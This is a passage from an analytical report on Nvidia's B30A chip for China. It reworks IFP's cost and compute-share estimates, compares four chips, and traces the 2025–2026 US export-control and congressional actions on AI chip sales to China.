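- **Energy: 0.8 times.** A B300 server draws 2.4 times as much power as a B30A server, and 2 ÷ 2.4 is about 0.8.

IFP then weighted these by their shares of a B300 cluster's cost, which it took from Epoch AI's data on 41 clusters used to train leading models:

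Relative cost = 0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24

The B30A cluster would thus cost 24% more, which IFP rounds to "about 20%".

Most of the inputs are weak, and IFP offers the result only as a high-level estimate. The card prices come from press reports, and the B30A was not yet on sale when its price was reported. IFP guessed the server prices from these card prices. It found that an H200 server cost about 10 times as much as one H200 card, and an H20 server 13 times as much as one H20 card. It then applied the H200 multiple to the B300 and the H20 multiple to the B30A.

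The second multiple is probably too high. IFP explains the difference by noting that a server's other parts cost roughly the same whichever cards it uses, so they make up a larger share of the price when the cards are cheap. But the B30A would cost twice as much as the H20, so that share should be smaller. At the midpoints of IFP's price ranges, the other parts cost about $58,000 in an H20 server and $70,000 in an H200 server. Adding these amounts to the price of eight cards gives $238,000 for a B30A server and $494,000 for a B300 server, and lowers the overall cost ratio to 1.14.

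IFP's power figure, 42% of a B300's, also comes from the H20 and H200. Half is a more natural guess, because the H20 is a full die with most of its arithmetic disabled, while the B30A would be one die running at full speed. The difference barely changes the total, since energy is such a small part of it.

Networking matters more. The B300 has 800 gigabits per second of network capacity per chip, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*. For a B30A with half the computing power, 400 might be enough, and networking twice as many chips might then cost much less than twice as much. But a larger cluster may need another layer of switches.

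Utilisation, the share of peak speed that a cluster achieves in real work, could push the cost up. IFP assumes it would be equal, because both chips have the same ratio of processing power to memory bandwidth. That ratio leaves out the extra coordination among twice as many chips. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Cost relative to a B300 cluster |
|---|---|
| IFP's inputs | 1.24 |
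| B30A card costs $20,000 | 1.16 |
| B30A card costs $24,000 | 1.30 |
| Other server parts have a fixed cost | 1.14 |
| B30A server draws half a B300 server's power | 1.26 |
| Networking costs no more in total | 1.05 |
| B30A utilisation is a tenth lower | 1.38 |

None of these changes would make the B30A a poor substitute for the B300. Under IFP's other assumptions, the B30A would have to sell for about $44,000, nearly the price of a B300, for the cluster to cost twice as much as one with B300s.

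*Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that B300 servers were on sale in China in November 2026 for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. That implies a US price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000, somewhat above IFP's earlier estimate of $530,000. A higher B300 price makes the B30A a better deal by comparison, though the B30A's price would probably have risen too. Two B30A servers at IFP's estimate would have cost about a sixth of what a Chinese buyer might pay for one smuggled B300 server. IFP compares Chinese labs with US labs, but for a Chinese lab without legal access to the B300, the savings from a legal B30A could have been far larger than the 24% penalty.

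### The four chips compared

In the table below, "official" means that Nvidia published the figure, "measured" that it comes from a physical card, "reported" that it comes from the press, analysts or sellers, and "inferred" that someone calculated or guessed it from other chips or from the export limits. TPP has the same status as the speeds used to calculate it. The H20's figures are marked "reported" because they come from the trade press and from a reseller's listing cited in Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*. Speeds are for dense calculations, in trillions of operations per second.

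| | H20 | RTX Pro 6000D | B30A | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 1 (reported) | 1 (inferred) | 1 (reported; GF Securities expected 2) | 2 (official) |
| FP4 | none (official, for Hopper) | unknown | 7,500 (inferred) | 15,000 (official) |
| FP8 | 296 (reported) | probably below 600 (inferred) | 2,500 (inferred) | 5,000 (official) |
| BF16 | 148 (reported) | probably below 300 (inferred) | 1,250 (inferred) | 2,500 (official) |
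| TPP | 2,368 (reported) | probably below 4,800 (inferred) | 30,000 (inferred) | 60,000 (official) |
| Memory type | HBM3 (reported) | GDDR7 (reported) | HBM (reported), probably HBM3e (inferred) | HBM3e (official) |
| Memory size | 96 GB (reported) | 84 GB (measured) | 144 GB (inferred) | 288 GB (official) |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s (reported) | 1.398 TB/s (reported) | 4 TB/s (inferred) | 8 TB/s (official) |
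| Link between GPUs | NVLink, 900 GB/s (reported) | PCIe, 128 GB/s (inferred) | NVLink, 900 GB/s (reported) | NVLink, 1,800 GB/s (official) |
| Power | 400 W (reported) | about 400 W (reported) | 700 W (inferred) | up to 1,400 W (official) |
| Price per card in 2025 | $10,000–12,000 (reported) | about $7,000 (reported) | $20,000–24,000 (reported) | about $53,000 (reported) |

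## How much computing power B30A sales would have given China

The effect of B30A sales would have depended mainly on how many Nvidia sold, because a lab can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. The October 2025 paper from IFP, which gives the most detailed estimates, compares the AI chips that the US and China would each gain in 2026 under nine scenarios. The results range from a 31-fold US advantage to a small Chinese lead. The paper counts chips in B300-equivalents, based on TPP, so a B30A counts as half.

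### The nine scenarios

IFP forecast that US companies would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, wherever the chips are made. It put Nvidia's share at 63%, the same as its share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. It assumed Chinese companies would produce 167,000, which is the average of two forecasts for Huawei (62,000 and 160,000) plus half as much again for other Chinese designers. It also assumed that US buyers would get 75% of the US-designed chips that don't go to China, and buyers in partner countries would get 25%.

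In the "conservative" case, China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output, equal to its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 export controls. If chipmakers cannot expand production, the calculation in millions of B300-equivalents is:

- Nvidia's output: 0.63 × 6.89 = 4.34
- Sales to China: 0.26 × 4.34 = 1.13
- China's total gain: 1.13 + 0.167 = 1.30
- US gain: 0.75 × (6.89 − 1.13) = 4.32
- US advantage: 4.32 ÷ 1.30 = 3.3

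If production can expand, Nvidia makes China's chips on top of everyone else's. The US then keeps its full 5.17 million, and its advantage is 4.0. The same steps reproduce the other results:

| Scenario | Supply | US-designed chips to China (millions) | China's gain (millions) | US gain (millions) | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | either | 0 | 0.17 | 5.17 | 31 |
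| No exports, smuggling | can grow | 0.28 | 0.44 | 5.17 | 11.7 |
| No exports, smuggling | fixed | 0.28 | 0.44 | 4.96 | 11.2 |
| Conservative sales | can grow | 1.13 | 1.30 | 5.17 | 4.0 |
| Conservative sales | fixed | 1.13 | 1.30 | 4.32 | 3.3 |
| Baseline sales | can grow | 1.95 | 2.12 | 5.17 | 2.4 |
| Baseline sales | fixed | 1.95 | 2.12 | 3.70 | 1.7 |
| Aggressive sales | can grow | 3.10 | 3.27 | 5.17 | 1.6 |
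| Aggressive sales | fixed | 3.10 | 3.27 | 2.84 | China leads by 1.1 |

In the baseline, China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output. IFP's precedent is 2024, when Chinese firms stockpiled chipmaking equipment and several foreign suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue there. The aggressive cases extend the 45% to every US chip company, including Google and Amazon, which normally rent out their chips and don't sell them. (For the aggressive case with growing supply, IFP's text has China buying 31% of planned output, but that would give an advantage of 2.2. The published 1.6 requires 45%, which becomes 31% of the total once production has grown.)

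### What drives the result

Sales volume has the largest effect on the US advantage in computing power. With fixed supply, raising China's share of Nvidia's output from 26% to 45% cuts that advantage from 3.3 to 1.7. Whether supply can grow makes little difference at low sales volumes and more at high ones.

The chip's exact speed matters less. If China bought the same 2.26 million cards but each had half the speed of the B300's slower, server version, the 3.3 would become 3.7. At the lowest estimate, half the speed of a B100, it would be 6.2, though buyers might order more cards if the price fell too. An error in the US production forecast would hardly matter, because IFP sets China's purchases as a share of that forecast. With 20% less US output, the result would be 3.2.

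The figure of 31 is much less stable, because it comes from dividing by a small and uncertain number. It rises to 56 using only the lower forecast for Huawei and falls to 22 using only the higher one. It also rests on the assumption that no chips are smuggled. IFP's summary compares 31 with "less than 4", but some smuggling would presumably continue under a ban, so the fairer comparison is between about 11 and 3.3 to 4.0. On that comparison, conservative B30A sales would have roughly tripled China's gain for the year, whereas IFP's comparison implies a factor of eight.

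All these ratios cover only chips gained in a single year. Counting computing power already in use would make them less extreme. IFP puts the existing US lead in AI supercomputing capacity at about five to one, and its figures for Nvidia's installed chips imply that the US entered 2026 with very roughly 4 million B300-equivalents. At that ratio, China would have had 0.8 million. Adding these stocks to the fixed-supply results reduces the 31-fold US lead to about 9-fold, raises the 3.3-fold US lead to about 4-fold, and turns China's 1.1-fold lead in the most extreme case into a 1.7-fold US lead.

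The five-to-one figure is uncertain. Lin Junyang, one of Alibaba's AI leads, said US computing power might be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours", according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter controls. But Lin may have been comparing particular companies rather than whole countries.

### The arguments for and against selling

Nvidia's argument is mostly about the market. Jensen Huang said in April 2026 that conceding China would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). At IFP's assumed price of $22,500 each, selling the 2.26 million B30As in the conservative case would have brought in about $51 billion.

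How much of that revenue would have been new depends on whether Nvidia could have expanded production. If it could not, it would have had to divert chips from other customers, who would also have paid for them. If it could, all the revenue would have been new and US buyers would have lost nothing directly, but China would still have gained 1.3 million B300-equivalents. The strongest commercial case for selling therefore depends on supply growing, but the shortage of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards in late 2026 suggests that it could not always grow fast enough.

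The strategic argument for selling is that Nvidia would take customers from Huawei and keep Chinese developers writing software for Nvidia chips, which makes switching harder. IFP replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to replace Nvidia's anyway. It estimates that the US and its partners have 35 to 38 times China's capacity for making advanced processor dies, after adjusting for quality. It also cites estimates that only 5% to 20% of Huawei's AI dies work, compared with a likely 60% to 80% for Blackwell, which raises the ratio to 170 or 180. Memory is even scarcer. IFP calculates that China's 2026 output of HBM would be enough for only 275,000 Ascend 910C chips. If Huawei sells everything it can make, Nvidia's sales would do little to reduce Huawei's.

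IFP also replies that Beijing will create demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington does, for example by keeping US chips out of critical infrastructure.

The best counterargument is that production limits change. In the same forecasts that IFP uses, China's main HBM maker, CXMT, increases its output from 40,000 stacks in 2025 to 2.2 million in 2026. A protected home market helps pay for such expansion. It also pushes Chinese engineers to fix Huawei's software, which they can do without more wafers. Selling B30As might have slowed both the expansion and the software work.

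That is a drawback of a ban, but it would build up over years, while the computing power from B30A sales would have arrived at once. IFP also proposes addressing the long-term problem more directly by ending sales to China of the machines used to make advanced chips, especially deep ultraviolet immersion lithography tools.

Events in 2026 supported IFP's view of Beijing's behaviour, but not of how long it would last. IFP expected Chinese restrictions on Nvidia chips to be "short-lived or reduced in scope", but a year later Beijing was still holding back large-scale imports of the H200, a better chip than anything Chinese companies made. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, cites The Information's finding that officials would let companies buy limited numbers for training but wanted them to favour Chinese processors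 for inference. Because Beijing decided how much of the market was open, US approval did not take much of it from Huawei, and Chinese buyers might never have received the millions of B30As in IFP's baseline.

### From "30% to 50% off" to a proposed ban

On August 11, 2025, eight days before Reuters reported on the B30A, President Donald Trump ruled out selling China the flagship Blackwell but said a deal was possible on a version with "30% to 50%" taken off. The B30A was at the weak end of that range. According to IFP, a White House adviser said in October that the administration would approve only less advanced chips, and only in quantities that preserved the US lead. By early November, the White House had told other agencies that it would not allow B30A sales.

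In December 2025, Trump approved the older H200 instead for selected Chinese customers. The January 2026 licensing rule then allowed case-by-case review of chips in that class. The B30A's inferred memory bandwidth was well within the rule's limit, but its TPP was too high unless the lowest estimate, half that of a B100, was right.

The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so its TPP is about half the B30A's, but the gap in training speed is much smaller. It also has more memory bandwidth than the B30A, at 4.8 TB/s. By withholding the B30A, the US mainly denied China a lower price. IFP lists H200 cards at $40,000 to $55,000 in 2025, about twice what it expected a B30A to cost.

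The US government approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and collected a 25% tariff by routing the chips through the US. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 25, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On November 17, Colette Kress, interim chief executive since Huang resigned the week before, said shipments had stopped but gave no reason. Beijing's import limits are the obvious explanation, but new export rules the US issued on November 16 may also have played a part.

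Trump's statements that month are compatible, though they sound contradictory. On November 18, he told Fox News that Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China "in two or three years", once it had something better, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). On November 29, he said no when a reporter asked whether China should have access to Blackwell, according to Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026).

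Congress may ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months through the AI Overwatch Act, which would also give it 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The defence bill would also include the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking of exported chips, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment, much as IFP proposed.

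Congressional leaders had not yet released the text of the package, and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but that doesn't guarantee that every provision will pass. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied successfully, with White House support, to remove a similar measure called the GAIN AI Act. Senator Jim Banks, the new bill's main sponsor, told Huang at a hearing on December 3 that Huang now claimed to support it. If the bill becomes law in December, the minimum ban will end in mid-2028, a few months before the earliest date Trump suggested.

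The bill has two categories of chips, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. The government would have to refuse all licences for the more powerful "restricted" chips, while "covered" chips are a wider group with lower thresholds. The B30A has almost twice the H200's TPP, so it would almost certainly count as restricted. Kommersant describes the bill as a ban on any Nvidia chips, which is probably too broad.

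It is harder to tell whether graphics-memory cards are restricted. Intel reportedly told its Chinese customers in April 2025 about three bandwidth limits. An earlier Senate text, Punchbowl News' *AI Overwatch Final Bill Text*, covers chips that reach any of the same three limits, which makes the report about Intel more credible. The RTX Pro 6000D and RTX Pro 5500 are just under the memory-bandwidth limit, and their links are slow enough to keep them under the other two.

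The cards could still count as "covered" under the bill, which includes any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2. Their processor die measures about 750 square millimetres, so a card just under 4,800 TPP would have a density of 6.4. Current rules exempt such a card if Nvidia did not design or market it for data centres, but the final bill may not keep that exemption. However, the 18-month ban seems aimed at much stronger chips.

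### What China obtained in 2026

Measured by TPP, an H200 equals 0.26 of a B300. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, awaiting shipment to the mainland. That is about 158,000 B300-equivalents, nearly as much as IFP's forecast for all Chinese production. Far fewer had reached the mainland. One source said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, and The Information reported that Beijing's total approvals might stay below 200,000, or 53,000 B300-equivalents. The RTX Pro 5500 would add only a few thousand B300-equivalents if Nvidia delivers tens of thousands of cards.

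Smuggling is harder to estimate. IFP's 4% comes from an estimate that China smuggled 140,000 chips in 2024. IFP treats these as H100s and compares them with that year's US production. Applying 4% to 2026 gives 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than seven times the computing power smuggled in 2024. This assumes that smuggling grew as fast as the whole industry.

Chinese buyers probably didn't spend enough on smuggled hardware to reach IFP's figure, which equals about 34,500 eight-GPU B300 servers. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) for a server with Blackwell chips and more than 6 million yuan for one with H200s, three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. At the Blackwell price, 34,500 servers would cost around $100 billion, though buyers would have paid less earlier in the year.

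Assuming IFP's production forecasts, 200,000 H200s and no smuggling, the US advantage in 2026 is about 23x. Including IFP's full smuggling estimate lowers it to about 10x, and releasing all the H200s in Hong Kong would lower it to 8x. That is still twice the 4.0x in IFP's mildest scenario for B30A sales.

None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP counts the chips that China buys or smuggles, and treats access to US cloud services only as a factor in supply. Renting can add a lot of computing power, since one overseas cluster of 10,000 B300s provides as much by TPP as 38,000 H200s. FDD Action cites DeepSeek's reliance on older Nvidia chips or rented capacity abroad for its main models as one reason to support the AI Overwatch Act.

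A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 aims to close this route. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That threshold equals only 200 B300s, or 25 eight-GPU servers, and operators cannot avoid it by spreading the work over linked sites. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned operations.

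Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The law firm thinks some of BIS's claims about whether those earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged. Faisal reports that Nvidia has said it will require smaller cloud companies outside the US to install software that can track its processors for government audits.
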